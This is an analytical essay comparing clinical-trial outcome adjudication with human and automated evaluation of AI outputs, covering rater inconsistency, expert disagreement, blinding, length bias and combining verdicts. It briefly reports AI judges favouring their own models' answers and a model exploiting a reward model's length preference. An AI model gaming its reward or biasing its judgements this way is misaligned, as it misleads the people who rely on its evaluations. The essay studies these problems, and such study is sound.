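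Comparing later deaths might show which definition was better, as it helped to assess the PURSUIT verdicts. In the investigators' fuller analysis, heart attacks under EXCEL's own definition raised the risk of cardiovascular death by a similar amount after either treatment. Heart attacks under the universal definition raised it about twelvefold after surgery but did not clearly raise it after stents. This supports the leadership's claim that its definition counted comparable events in the two groups. But the review reports that in SYNTAX, enzyme rises predicted survival after surgery only when an electrocardiogram or scan backed them up.

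Even perfect survival data would not settle whether "heart attack" should mean any serious damage to heart muscle or only damage that shortens life. In *How should procedure-related myocardial infarction be defined, and does it matter?*, Stone, one of EXCEL's principal investigators, calls the definition a "make or break" decision for a trial. The definition can also decide the result when a developer compares how often two AI models give unsafe answers. If the rules count a missing warning as unsafe, the terser model will probably lose, however careful the adjudicators are.

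### Ratings from people with no settled opinion

The doctors in the EXCEL dispute at least held firm views. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many people who rate AI outputs lack firm views, and that developers record these raters' answers as preferences anyway.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Drawing on this survey research, Ghafouri and colleagues call such a response a *non-attitude*, meaning that the person has no opinion and answers only because the task requires it. A *constructed preference* carries more information, because the person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out, though different wording might produce a different view. A *genuine preference*, at the far end of the spectrum, stays much the same over time and across wordings. A separate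 category, the *measurement artifact*, covers misread tasks and other failures of the process.

Four proposed tests check whether a person's answers are consistent. A developer can show the person the same item again later, reword it, change the order of the answer options, or check whether the person takes a consistent position on related items. None of these tests detects when people interpret the question differently from one another. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all four, and so will someone who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". To find such differences, the developer has to interview people or compare response patterns between groups.

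PRISM includes 683 pairs of near-identical items where the same person rated both. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of these pairs. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, scores differed by that much in 36% of 673 pairs, though these pairs were less closely matched. One rater gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to almost the same request in different words.

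To find the cause of the inconsistency, the researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had rated the same exchange more than once and the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

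These are shares of the inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that 57% of all labels are non-attitudes. The researchers also classified each inconsistency by content, calling it a non-attitude if the exchange was too bland to have an opinion about. That makes it hard to separate a lack of opinion from a lack of attention. The researchers respond that inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks.

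The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The inconsistent raters' errors were therefore pulling the results toward leniency rather than cancelling out.

This doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select severe raters rather than thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. The 18.6% is best read as measuring how much the verdicts depend on who stays in the panel.

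### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely three certified psychiatrists agreed about AI answers to people with mental health problems. The researchers wrote 90 prompts, covering conditions from ADHD to suicidal thinking, and collected answers to each from four language models. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist scored all 360 answers on eight five-point scales without knowing which model had written them.

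Agreement was poor on every scale. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 count as poor under a common guideline. The psychiatrists disagreed more when rating answers about suicide than answers about ADHD. The difference was statistically reliable but small. Scores were on average 0.60 points from the panel's mean for suicide and 0.46 points for ADHD.

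The lowest figure was for "boundaries", which covers how clearly an answer explains the limits of an AI system. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2. Expert A gave 170 answers a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2. In an interview, Expert C said that a high score required the answer to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

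The paper also emphasizes another statistic for this scale, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was −0.203, which the paper interprets as meaning that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But a constant gap between raters can produce a negative value alone. If each of three raters gave every answer a single fixed score, and the three scores differed, alpha would be about −0.5. Expert C's scores hardly varied, so they show little about which answers C thought better or worse.

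Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts worked from different clinical frameworks. Expert A put avoiding harm first, Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and Expert C emphasised cultural context. Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers doubt that more discussion would help, since the experts had already trained together and would have to abandon defensible positions to agree.

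The interviews make this explanation plausible, but each framework had only one representative, so the study can't separate the effect of a framework from that of the person who holds it. The psychiatrists also didn't score any answer twice, so the researchers couldn't measure how consistent each one was. The scores for potential harm are hard to interpret too. The paper treats Expert C's high scores as a sign of strictness, but its description of the method says that 5 is the best score on every scale. If 5 meant "least harmful", Expert C considered the answers safer than the others did.

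Some of the disagreement also had more ordinary causes. Expert B reported having to imagine who would receive each answer, and suspected that colleagues imagined someone else. Adding a few facts about the user to the case file would reduce that problem. The rules on boundaries could also have said whether an explicit reminder was necessary, which would probably have removed much of the gap between A and C. But whoever wrote that rule would still have to decide which psychiatrist was right about what an AI system owes its users. A vague definition can therefore produce the same split as a difference of values, and clarifying the definition can reveal that difference.

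### Keeping the disagreement and still reaching a verdict

Jafari and colleagues want developers to keep expert disagreement and learn from it. If one expert gives a 4 and another a 2, the average is 3, a score neither would defend. Jafari and colleagues regard averaging as a policy choice that looks like a statistical step. Kraus and Kroll agree that developers should preserve disagreement on subjective questions, but they reject the view that every response is equally valid, because people make slips on subjective tasks too.

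A developer still has to act when labellers disagree. A chatbot answering a suicidal user either includes a reminder that it is an AI or leaves it out, and a flagged output either goes through or is blocked. Kraus and Kroll accept that some tasks require a single answer even when the labellers are bound to disagree. For example, a developer who needs one reference summary of a meeting can have the labellers discuss their differences or ask another person to break the tie.

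This reply is right about the final decision, but it doesn't justify discarding the separate votes beforehand. Suppose three experts score one answer 3, 3 and 3, and another 5, 3 and 1. Both average 3, so a developer who stored only the averages can't tell them apart. The individual scores would show that one expert thought the second answer terrible, and the developer could send it for further review.

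Before collecting verdicts, a developer can often split a contested question into parts. "Does this answer set proper boundaries?" contains at least two factual questions: whether the answer says it comes from an AI, and whether it suggests professional help. Adjudicators should agree on those almost every time. Whether suggesting help is enough when the answer doesn't say it comes from an AI is a policy question. The developer can settle it once, in the charter, and name the person responsible for the choice. Splitting can go too far, as the television study showed, so it is worth asking a few ordinary users whether the combined result still matches their judgement.

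Splitting also lets analysts change the policy later without repeating the review. If EXCEL's committee records each enzyme level and each supporting sign separately, analysts can apply either definition to the same patients. The sensible rule for AI evaluations is to choose the main definition before seeing the results and to report the main alternative beside it. Taggart says EXCEL's protocol contained this rule.

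For questions that can't be split, the developer can store every verdict and who gave it. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical framework before they start, so that later users of the data can see, for example, that only the safety-first raters approved an answer. A crisis hotline's team could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no such obvious choice, because it doesn't know who the next user will be. Showing each adjudicator a few items twice takes little extra work and keeps non-attitudes from being mistaken for sincere disagreement.

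Some items should be marked "undecidable". The form needs to offer that option, because adjudicators who can't choose it will usually pick an answer anyway. When survey researchers add "I don't know" to a question, the distribution of responses shifts sharply. The form should also ask why the item is undecidable. Adjudicators who lack information need a fuller case file, but if there is no agreed standard, whoever owns the policy needs to make a decision. In live review, the developer needs a default for undecidable items, such as holding the output until a senior person has looked at it.

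A benchmark's developer can leave undecidable items out of the accuracy score, since they have no correct answer. This can make the task look more clear-cut than it is. If the psychiatrists' disagreements are typical, a disproportionate number of the excluded items would be about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer does the most damage. A developer who excludes items should publish how many there were and what they were about.

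## Choosing which cases adjudicators see and what the case file shows

A developer who leaves undecidable items out of a score changes the result by choosing the cases. Most of this choosing happens before any adjudicator opens a file. Trial staff decide which events go to the committee, AI developers decide which outputs a person will look at, and both decide what each file contains. Even perfect adjudicators can't make up for cases they never see or documents missing from the file.

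### Events that nobody reported

A committee that sees only the events doctors report can remove false reports, but it can't find events the doctors missed. The GLASSY study measured how many events such a committee would miss. It used patients from GLOBAL LEADERS, a trial of anti-clotting treatments after procedures to open narrowed heart arteries. Doctors in that trial knew which treatment each patient was getting, and almost all of their reports counted without review. In GLASSY, a blinded committee judged the events of 7,585 of the trial's 15,991 patients (Leonardi et al., 2021, *Comparison of Investigator-Reported and Clinical Event Committee–Adjudicated Outcome Events in GLASSY*). Those 7,585 patients came from the 20 hospitals that had recruited the most.

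The committee read both the doctors' reports and cases from a computer search, which looked through the trial's forms for signs of events the doctors had not reported. A cardiologist discarded the cases from the search that clearly would not qualify. The table covers heart attacks, bleeding, strokes and clots in stents.

| | Judged by the committee | Confirmed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by doctors | 1,963 | 1,726 | 237 |
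| Found only by searching | 432 | 377 | 55 |

The doctors had therefore missed 377 of the 2,103 confirmed events, or 18%, although they had the same definitions as the committee. More than two-thirds of the missed events were bleeds.

If the committee's verdicts are correct, the doctors' own count of 1,963 was about 7% too low. A committee that reviewed only their reports would have cut the count to 1,726, or 18% too low. The total would have become less accurate even though the individual verdicts improved, because the false reports had offset some of the missed events. For heart attacks, the two errors cancelled exactly. Doctors reported 288, the committee rejected 56 of those, and the search added another 56.

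The 18% is probably a minimum, because the search could use only what the hospitals had entered on the trial's forms. The committee confirmed 87% of the cases the search found, which Leonardi et al. regard as a sign of efficiency, but a search with so few false alarms probably missed cases with weaker signs. PURSUIT's search was much broader, and the committee rejected most of the cases it found.

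In GLASSY, the doctors' specificity for heart attacks was 35% (30 out of 86), but those 86 non-events were all cases that a doctor or the search had found suspicious. The figure leaves out thousands of patients who had no sign of a heart attack and whom the doctors rightly did not report. Including them would raise specificity to about 99%. Anyone who calculates an AI monitor's specificity from suspicious outputs alone will get a similarly misleading figure.

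### The harm that a review of flagged outputs misses

Suppose an AI system produces a million outputs in a week, of which 1,000 are harmful. An automated monitor flags 2,000 outputs, including 600 of the harmful ones, and human reviewers judge every flagged output correctly. They confirm 600 harmful outputs, so the developer reports a harm rate of 0.06%, although the true rate is 0.10%.

Better reviewers can't close this gap, which can also distort comparisons. Suppose a new model also produces 1,000 harmful outputs, but in a style the monitor detects less often, and the monitor flags only 300. The new model will look half as harmful as the old one. This differential error arises even though the reviewers made no mistakes. Conversely, improving the monitor can make an unchanged model look more harmful, because the reported harm rate rises.

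Reviewers can estimate the missed harm by reading a random sample of unflagged outputs, but the sample has to be large. In the example, 400 of the 998,000 unflagged outputs are harmful, or about one in 2,500. A sample of 5,000 will contain two on average, and the chance that it contains none is

$$\left(1 - \frac{400}{998{,}000}\right)^{5000} \approx 0.13$$

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more in such a sample. If they wrongly label one in every 1,000 harmless outputs as harmful, they will add about five false cases to the two real ones. Scaling up all seven gives an estimate of 1,400 missed harmful outputs instead of 400. A second reviewer should therefore check every output in the sample that the first reviewer labels harmful.

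Reviewers can read fewer outputs if the developer samples most heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 50,000 outputs scored just below the monitor's threshold, and 300 of the 400 missed cases are among them. Reviewers who read 2,500 of these should find about 15 misses. Because they read one in 20, multiplying by 20 gives the correct estimate of 300. The developer still needs a random sample of the remaining outputs, because the monitor may give its lowest scores to kinds of harm that nobody anticipated. GLASSY used a search but no random sample, so it can't show how many events left no trace on the forms.

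Benchmarks can also leave out cases. In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), AI models ranked one another's answers, and the researchers excluded cases in which a model had failed to answer. They acknowledge that this may bias the selection. For example, a model that fails mostly on hard prompts would be compared mostly on easy ones.

### X-rays with and without the doctor's notes

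*The impact of clinical data on the evaluation of tibial fracture healing* (Dijkman, Busse and colleagues, 2011) tested how the contents of a case file affect verdicts. Three orthopaedic surgeons judged when patients' broken shinbones had healed, without knowing which treatment each patient had received. The surgeons had X-rays from up to seven visits over a year. To count as healed, a break had to be bridged by bone on at least three of the four sides shown on the X-rays.

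The surgeons first judged the X-rays separately and agreed on the visit at which each bone had healed. Immediately afterwards, they read the treating surgeons' notes from each visit and reconsidered. Of the 47 patients whose bones had healed, 19 (40%) got a new healing date, 9 of them earlier and 10 later. Before the analysis, the researchers asked other surgeons how large a change would matter, and 9 of the 17 who replied chose 5%.

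Kappa fell from 0.79 with X-rays alone to 0.68 with the notes, but the drop was not statistically significant. Fifteen of the 19 changes came at the visits three to five months after surgery, when many bones are only partly healed. Kappa was lowest in that period, at 0.66 without the notes and 0.52 with them.

The notes could have informed the surgeons or biased them. They contained evidence that an X-ray can't show, such as whether the patient was in pain, could put weight on the leg or had gone back to work. When notes changed a verdict from unhealed to healed, 94% of their comments on these points were favourable, compared with 46% when the verdict stayed unhealed. Dijkman and colleagues recommend including notes because surgeons use both notes and X-rays in ordinary practice, though they accept that notes may lead adjudicators to read too much or too little into an image.

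The answer depends on the question in the charter. Pain has no bearing on whether bone bridges three sides of a break, so a surgeon who sees a third bridge only after reading that the patient walks comfortably has been biased by the notes. But the notes are essential if the question is whether the patient has recovered. The surgeons may have answered the narrower question first and the broader one second, in which case both verdicts could be right.

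The study has no comparison group of surgeons who looked at the X-rays twice without notes, so some of the 19 changes may have happened even without the notes. The close match between the comments and the changes suggests that the notes prompted most of them. The even split between earlier and later dates is only partly reassuring, because the notes could still favour one treatment if the changes to earlier dates were mostly in one treatment group and the changes to later dates mostly in the other.

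The lower kappa is a weak argument against including the notes. Adjudicators who see less evidence have less to disagree about, so leaving useful evidence out of the case files can raise agreement.

Trial staff can avoid choosing between the two files by recording the adjudicator's verdict both before and after they see the extra material, but few do. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies in which panels made diagnoses. Only two studies had the panel diagnose each patient first without the result of the test under study and then with it. Most panels worked from paper summaries, and panels in only nine studies also saw original material such as scans. An adjudicator of AI outputs could judge an answer by itself, then again after seeing the user's earlier messages or a reference answer.

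### What blinding prevents

Blinding removes information from the case file. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) measured how much this matters in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* by combining 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome. Most of the outcomes were subjective, such as whether a wound had healed.

They compared odds ratios, which divide the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment by the odds without it. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors', an exaggeration of 36%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96 for the 0.64. If half the untreated patients fail to heal and blinded assessors find that 44% of treated patients fail, the odds ratio is about 0.80. With the average bias, unblinded assessors would report an odds ratio of about 0.51, as if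 only 34% of treated patients had failed.

High agreement can hide this bias. In the 12 trials with suitable data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Changing the verdicts on a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the difference between their estimates of the treatment's effect. Overall, the unblinded assessors were more lenient towards both groups, recording 18% fewer failures than the blinded ones in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups. Their extra leniency towards treated patients made the treatments look better.

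Other evidence is less clear. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects* (2020) found no average difference between trials with and without blinded assessors. But it compared different trials, and those that skip blinding may differ in other ways that hide its effect. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* also found a negligible effect when objective and subjective outcomes were pooled, but found exaggerated treatment effects for subjective outcomes alone. This is only partly independent support, since its figure for yes-or-no outcomes comes from Hróbjartsson and colleagues. *The impact of blinding on trial results* treats comparisons within the same trial as more reliable than comparisons between trials.

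The comparisons within trials are more convincing because both kinds of assessor judged largely the same patients. The 36% figure may not apply in other settings, since it comes mostly from small trials of surgery and other procedures. Still, many judgements about AI answers are at least as subjective as judging whether a wound has healed, so hiding which model wrote an answer is a sensible precaution.

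### How the treatment leaks into the file

Someone who knows which treatment a patient received can bias the case file they prepare, even if the adjudicator doesn't know the treatment. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a researcher who knows the treatment and writes a summary for a blinded committee. If the researcher plays down a complication, the committee's verdict will reflect that bias.

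Two trials dealt with the problem by leaving less to judgement. TRIGGER compared policies on blood transfusion for patients with bleeding in the upper gut. Each hospital followed one policy, so all its staff knew the treatment and none could write a blinded summary. The trial therefore counted further bleeding only if doctors saw it during an internal examination or surgery, or on a scan. This rule may have missed a few bleeds in patients too ill for a procedure. In TAPPS, which compared treatments for fluid around the lungs, the treating doctor could decide alone to order another drainage only if an X-ray showed fluid filling at least a third of the space. Otherwise a blinded colleague had to agree.

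Original evidence can also reveal the treatment. The SPRINT trial compared two ways of fixing a broken shinbone with a metal nail, one of which used thicker nails. *Study to prospectively evaluate reamed intramedually nails in patients with tibial fractures* (2008) explains that staff cropped the X-rays to show only the fracture site, because the size of the nail could have revealed the treatment. The nail runs through the break, so part of it presumably remained visible. Trial staff can test whether a step like this works by asking adjudicators to guess the treatment. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the file still contains clues to the treatment.

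SPRINT's leaders also blinded themselves. They first saw the results labelled "treatment A" and "treatment B", and wrote down how they would interpret them under each possible assignment of the labels before learning which treatment was which. A developer comparing two AI models could easily do the same.

The risk is greater when an AI agent works alone on a long task. A reviewer who reads only the agent's final report relies on a case file written by the system under review. The finished work, the test results and a log of the agent's actions are better evidence, as long as the person choosing extracts from them doesn't know which system produced the work.

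### How presentation changes verdicts on AI answers

Labels can change people's verdicts on identical text. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) showed 556 people pairs of short passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau in translation and one by the language model GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. People who saw no labels chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. The figure was 47.8% among people who saw correct labels and 61.5% among people who saw the labels reversed. Reversing the labels therefore raised GPT-4's share by nearly 14 percentage points and changed which author people chose more often.

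Those labels contrasted a human with an AI. Two other experiments tested the effect of naming competing models, using AI judges instead of people, and got different results. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude chose its own answers 46.7% of the time without labels and 60% with them, while ChatGPT's rate fell from 50% to 44.7%. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges favoured their own models' answers to medical questions even when the names were hidden, and showing the names reduced the bias by only about 8%. The researchers think the judges were responding to style, formatting or habits of reasoning. People who use one chatbot every day might recognise its style too, so hiding the names may not fully blind them.

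*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on length. The researchers instructed a model to produce legal work at three levels of quality, then asked 51 lawyers to judge it. The better version was nearly always longer, and in direct comparisons the lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time.

Twelve of the lawyers later judged 300 of their pairs again. The researchers had left the better answer in each pair unchanged but had the model rewrite the worse one at greater length. For example, a worse answer that had been 400 words shorter than the better one was now about 400 words longer. The lawyers had originally chosen the better answer in 70.3% of these pairs, but now they chose it in only 43.7%.

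Yang and colleagues separate the effect of length, $L$, from the effect of everything else, $Q$, by assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives $L$ = 13.3 percentage points and $Q$ = 7.0, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the better answer's original lead. Some of the preference for length may be reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more useful analysis and rewriting may have improved the worse answer. With only 12 lawyers, the split is also imprecise.

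Length seems to matter less in ordinary collections of human preferences. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. In *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese project, people tended to prefer the longer answer when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was large. Neither project varied length while holding quality constant, so a bias towards length could be hidden if the longer answers were worse in other ways. Training can amplify even a mild preference for length. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) suggests that one of its models exploited such a preference, and that model's answers became much longer than those the reward model had learned from.

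The length of an answer may also affect whether people notice mistakes. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people whether AI answers to reasoning questions were correct. The participants caught an estimated 54% of the wrong answers of medium length, 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones. This is weak evidence that medium length is best, because only seven answers were wrong and some mistakes may have been easier to spot. The "long" answers had at most 150 words, which is much shorter than many chatbot replies.

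Evidence on confident tone is less direct. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that AI-written arguments for or against an answer changed how plausible people rated it. Those arguments gave reasons as well as conveying a tone, so it may have been sensible for people to change their ratings. To isolate tone, researchers would need to show people a hedged and a confident version of an answer that make the same claims.

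The form of the question also matters. Yang and colleagues had the lawyers compare answers directly on some tasks and score each answer against written criteria on others. The lawyers chose the better answer 66.9% of the time in direct comparisons, while their scores put it ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Direct comparison was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement instead of 4.7. But much of its advantage in accuracy may come from the length of the answers. By the calculation above, the lawyers would have chosen the better answer in about 57% of pairs if length had favoured neither side, which is close to the scoring result. That comparison is rough because the 57% comes from a subset of the pairs, and nobody repeated the scoring with the lengths reversed.

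Direct comparison may also have been fast partly because lawyers took shortcuts, such as favouring the longer answer. Two experiments tested the effect of time limits on related tasks. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes earlier work in which people decided whether someone had broken a rule. Those who had to wait 15 seconds relied more on the rule's exact wording than those who had to answer within 4 seconds. A rushed reviewer might therefore apply the same charter differently from one with time to think. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time judged relevance and trustworthiness better than people in a hurry, though continuous access to an AI assistant made them worse at judging trustworthiness.

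### Which cues a developer can hide

A useful rule is to show adjudicators only what the eventual user will see. They don't need the model's name to judge an answer, but the answer's length and tone are part of what they are judging.

| Cue | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Model's name | Remove it from the form and from the answer itself |
| Order of the answers | Randomise it |
| Headings, bold type and lists | Use one format for all answers, if users will see that format too |
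| Length | Keep it, and report separately how often the longer answer wins |
| Confident tone | Keep it, and ask separately whether the claims are correct |
| Form of the question and time limit | Keep them the same for every model, and record the time taken |

Formatting is the hardest part of the case file to classify. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* removed formatting and stylistic markers typical of particular models where possible. This makes the model harder to recognise, but it also removes headings that might have helped a reader, so the adjudicator may judge a version of the answer that no user will see.

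As with the surgeons' notes, what the case file should show depends on the question. If the developer only wants to know whether an answer is accurate, someone can copy its factual claims into a plain list, and the adjudicator can check them without seeing the answer's length or tone. Whoever makes the list should not know which model wrote the answer. If the question is which of two answers would help a user more, adjudicators need to read both in full, because excessive length or overconfidence may make an answer less helpful.

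## Combining the verdicts of several adjudicators

Adjudicators who read the same complete case file still disagree, so somebody has to combine their verdicts into one answer. The usual methods are to count votes, ask a third reader, hold a discussion, or give more weight to the adjudicators who seem most accurate. These methods work best when adjudicators make different mistakes and achieve little when everyone makes the same ones.

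### Thirty physicians and 319 poor outcomes

Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, asked 30 American and Canadian physicians to judge the same 319 cases. In each case, a patient had a new or worsening problem after leaving hospital. The physicians rated on a six-point scale how far medical care, rather than the underlying disease, had caused the problem. A rating of 4 or more counted as an "adverse event". They had standard training but could not compare verdicts.

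The number of adverse events each physician found ranged from 22 to 218. No case got a yes vote from all 30 physicians, though one got 28. Median kappa across the 435 pairs of physicians was 0.26, and individual pairs ranged from −0.07, slightly worse than chance, to 0.62. Country, years in practice, reviewing experience and involvement in lawsuits did not predict how a physician voted.

Nobody knows which of the 319 cases really were adverse events. *Latent class analysis* estimates the physicians' accuracy anyway. It assumes that each case belongs to one of two hidden classes, event or non-event, and that physician $j$ has a fixed sensitivity $s_j$ and specificity $c_j$. If $\pi$ is the share of cases that are events, and $v_j$ is 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no, the probability of a particular set of votes is

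$$P(v) = \pi \prod_j s_j^{v_j}(1-s_j)^{1-v_j} + (1-\pi)\prod_j (1-c_j)^{v_j}c_j^{1-v_j}$$

A computer searches for the values that make the actual votes most probable. It starts with a rough guess about which cases are events and scores each physician against it. It then uses the scores to improve the guess, giving more weight to physicians who scored well, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

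This method estimated the physicians' sensitivity at 0.06 to 0.93 and their specificity at 0.50 to 0.98. A simpler version, which assumed that all physicians were equally accurate, estimated sensitivity at 0.64, specificity at 0.83 and the share of events at 47.6%.

These estimates depend on agreement, and Forster and colleagues acknowledge that "agreement defines accuracy". If 29 of the 30 physicians overlook the same drug interaction, the analysis will probably class the case as a non-event, counting those 29 as correct and the one who noticed as wrong. If all 30 overlook it, their shared error can't be distinguished from a correct verdict. The physician with a sensitivity of 0.06 may have been careless or may have had a different idea of what counts as harm from care, and it's impossible to tell which from the votes.

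The formula also multiplies the physicians' probabilities together, which is valid only if their votes are independent once the class of the case is fixed. The results suggest they were not. If they were, then with a specificity of 0.83, all 30 physicians would vote no on a non-event with probability 0.83³⁰, or about 0.4%. We would then expect less than one unanimous no among some 167 non-events, but there were seven. Some cases were evidently easier than others, so the physicians probably also tended to go wrong on the same hard ones. Forster and colleagues suggest a deeper problem, that medical care can contribute to a bad outcome to varying degrees, so the two classes may be too crude.

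### What a second and third opinion add

If the physicians' errors were independent, a few votes would be quite informative. When two average physicians both say yes, the probability that the case is an adverse event is

$$\frac{0.476 \times 0.64^2}{0.476 \times 0.64^2 + 0.524 \times 0.17^2} \approx 0.93$$

where 0.17 is the chance that a physician says yes to a non-event. A note in the paper says that two reviewers can give at most 75% certainty, but the paper's own method gives 93%. A single yes from a single physician gives 77%. The same calculation for three physicians gives:

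| Yes votes out of three | Probability of an adverse event |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 98% |

Anyone who wants 95% certainty therefore needs three yes votes out of three. But three average physicians would all say yes to only 26% of true events (0.64³), so requiring unanimity would miss most of them.

A majority vote is less strict. Its sensitivity is the chance that at least two of the three say yes to a true event:

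$$3 \times 0.64^2 \times 0.36 + 0.64^3 \approx 0.70$$

The majority verdict has a specificity of 0.92, nine percentage points higher than a single physician's. Its sensitivity is six points higher, and its overall accuracy is 82%, compared with 74% for one physician.

Correlated errors shrink this gain. Suppose that in half the cases, the discharge summary is so persuasive that all three physicians vote as one, and in the other half they vote independently. Each physician is exactly as accurate as before. Three yes votes now give a probability of

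$$\frac{0.476 \times (0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.64^3)}{0.476 \times (0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.64^3) + 0.524 \times (0.5 \times 0.17 + 0.5 \times 0.17^3)} \approx 0.82$$

instead of 0.98. If the physicians always voted as one, three yes votes would be worth no more than one, or 77%.

Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, simulated how assessors' errors affect a trial's chance of detecting a real treatment effect. With 1,000 patients and no errors, that chance was 80%. A single assessor who misjudged 20% of events and 20% of non-events reduced it to about 40%. A majority vote of three assessors raised it to 55.9% when their errors were weakly correlated (0.10), but three did no better than one when the correlation was 0.90. Even with the weak correlation, going from five assessors to seven added only 3.7 percentage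 points.

According to the paper's recommendations, more than three assessors will rarely help, because published agreement between assessors is often above 0.50. That inference is doubtful, because agreement between adjudicators includes cases where both are right. Two adjudicators who are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, have a kappa of 0.64 when half the cases are events. A high kappa therefore doesn't show that a further opinion would be redundant.

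When single verdicts are very unreliable, the number of adjudicators needed can be impractical. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, which draws on 134,000 reviews of grant applications, estimates that the four funders it covers would need 8 to 15 independent reviewers per application for the average score to reach a reliability of 0.75. Jafari and colleagues' study used three psychiatrists, and by the standard formula for averaged scores it would have needed 8 to 32 to reach that level, depending on the scale. Even with that many adjudicators, the average would be stable but not necessarily correct.

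### Agreement that disappears outside the room

Discussion looks like a cheaper solution, since one reader can point out a test result that another overlooked. An experiment tested how much it helps. Thirteen board-certified physicians completed 741 reviews of the records of 95 hospital patients. The patients had suffered serious problems linked to abnormal laboratory results, such as kidney failure, dangerous potassium levels or poisoning by the heart drug digoxin.

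Each physician first reviewed a record alone and rated how far medical care had caused the problem and how good the care had been. Pairs of physicians then discussed their differences, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the record again. The researchers measured reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect, both within pairs and between physicians from different pairs.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
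|---|---|---|
| Cause, same pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Cause, different pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care, same pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Quality of care, different pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The researchers called the improvement illusory. If discussion had brought physicians closer to what the record showed, physicians from different pairs should also have agreed more with each other, but their agreement hardly improved. Discussion had mostly moved physicians closer to their own partners. One pair might settle on "caused by care" and another on "caused by disease" for the same patient, so the official verdict would depend on which pair reviewed the file.

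Even before discussing the record, partners agreed more than strangers did (0.46 against 0.36). The researchers suspected that physicians who work in pairs learn to be consistent with each other. If so, even the first verdicts of a long-standing team are not fully independent. Reliability across pairs rose slightly after discussion, and the experiment doesn't show that discussion made the verdicts worse. But agreement among people who have discussed a record is a poor guide to whether anyone else would agree.

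The same pattern is stronger among grant reviewers. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 among individual reviewers before they met and 0.67 within panels after discussion. Between panels it was −0.05, so one panel's score did not help predict another's.

Researchers often report only the agreement within one panel, which can overstate how reliable its verdicts are. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, three reviewers judged whether medical care had harmed patients, with at least two reviewers on each case. Kappa between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.14 to 0.33 at first, and from 0.62 to 0.76 after they re-rated the cases. All three belonged to one team, so the increase can't show whether a different team would have reached the same verdicts. The same problem arises when an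 AI developer reports that annotators "reached 90% agreement after discussion". It is more useful to give a sample of cases to a second panel that has had no contact with the first, and measure how well the two panels agree.

### When someone can point to the evidence

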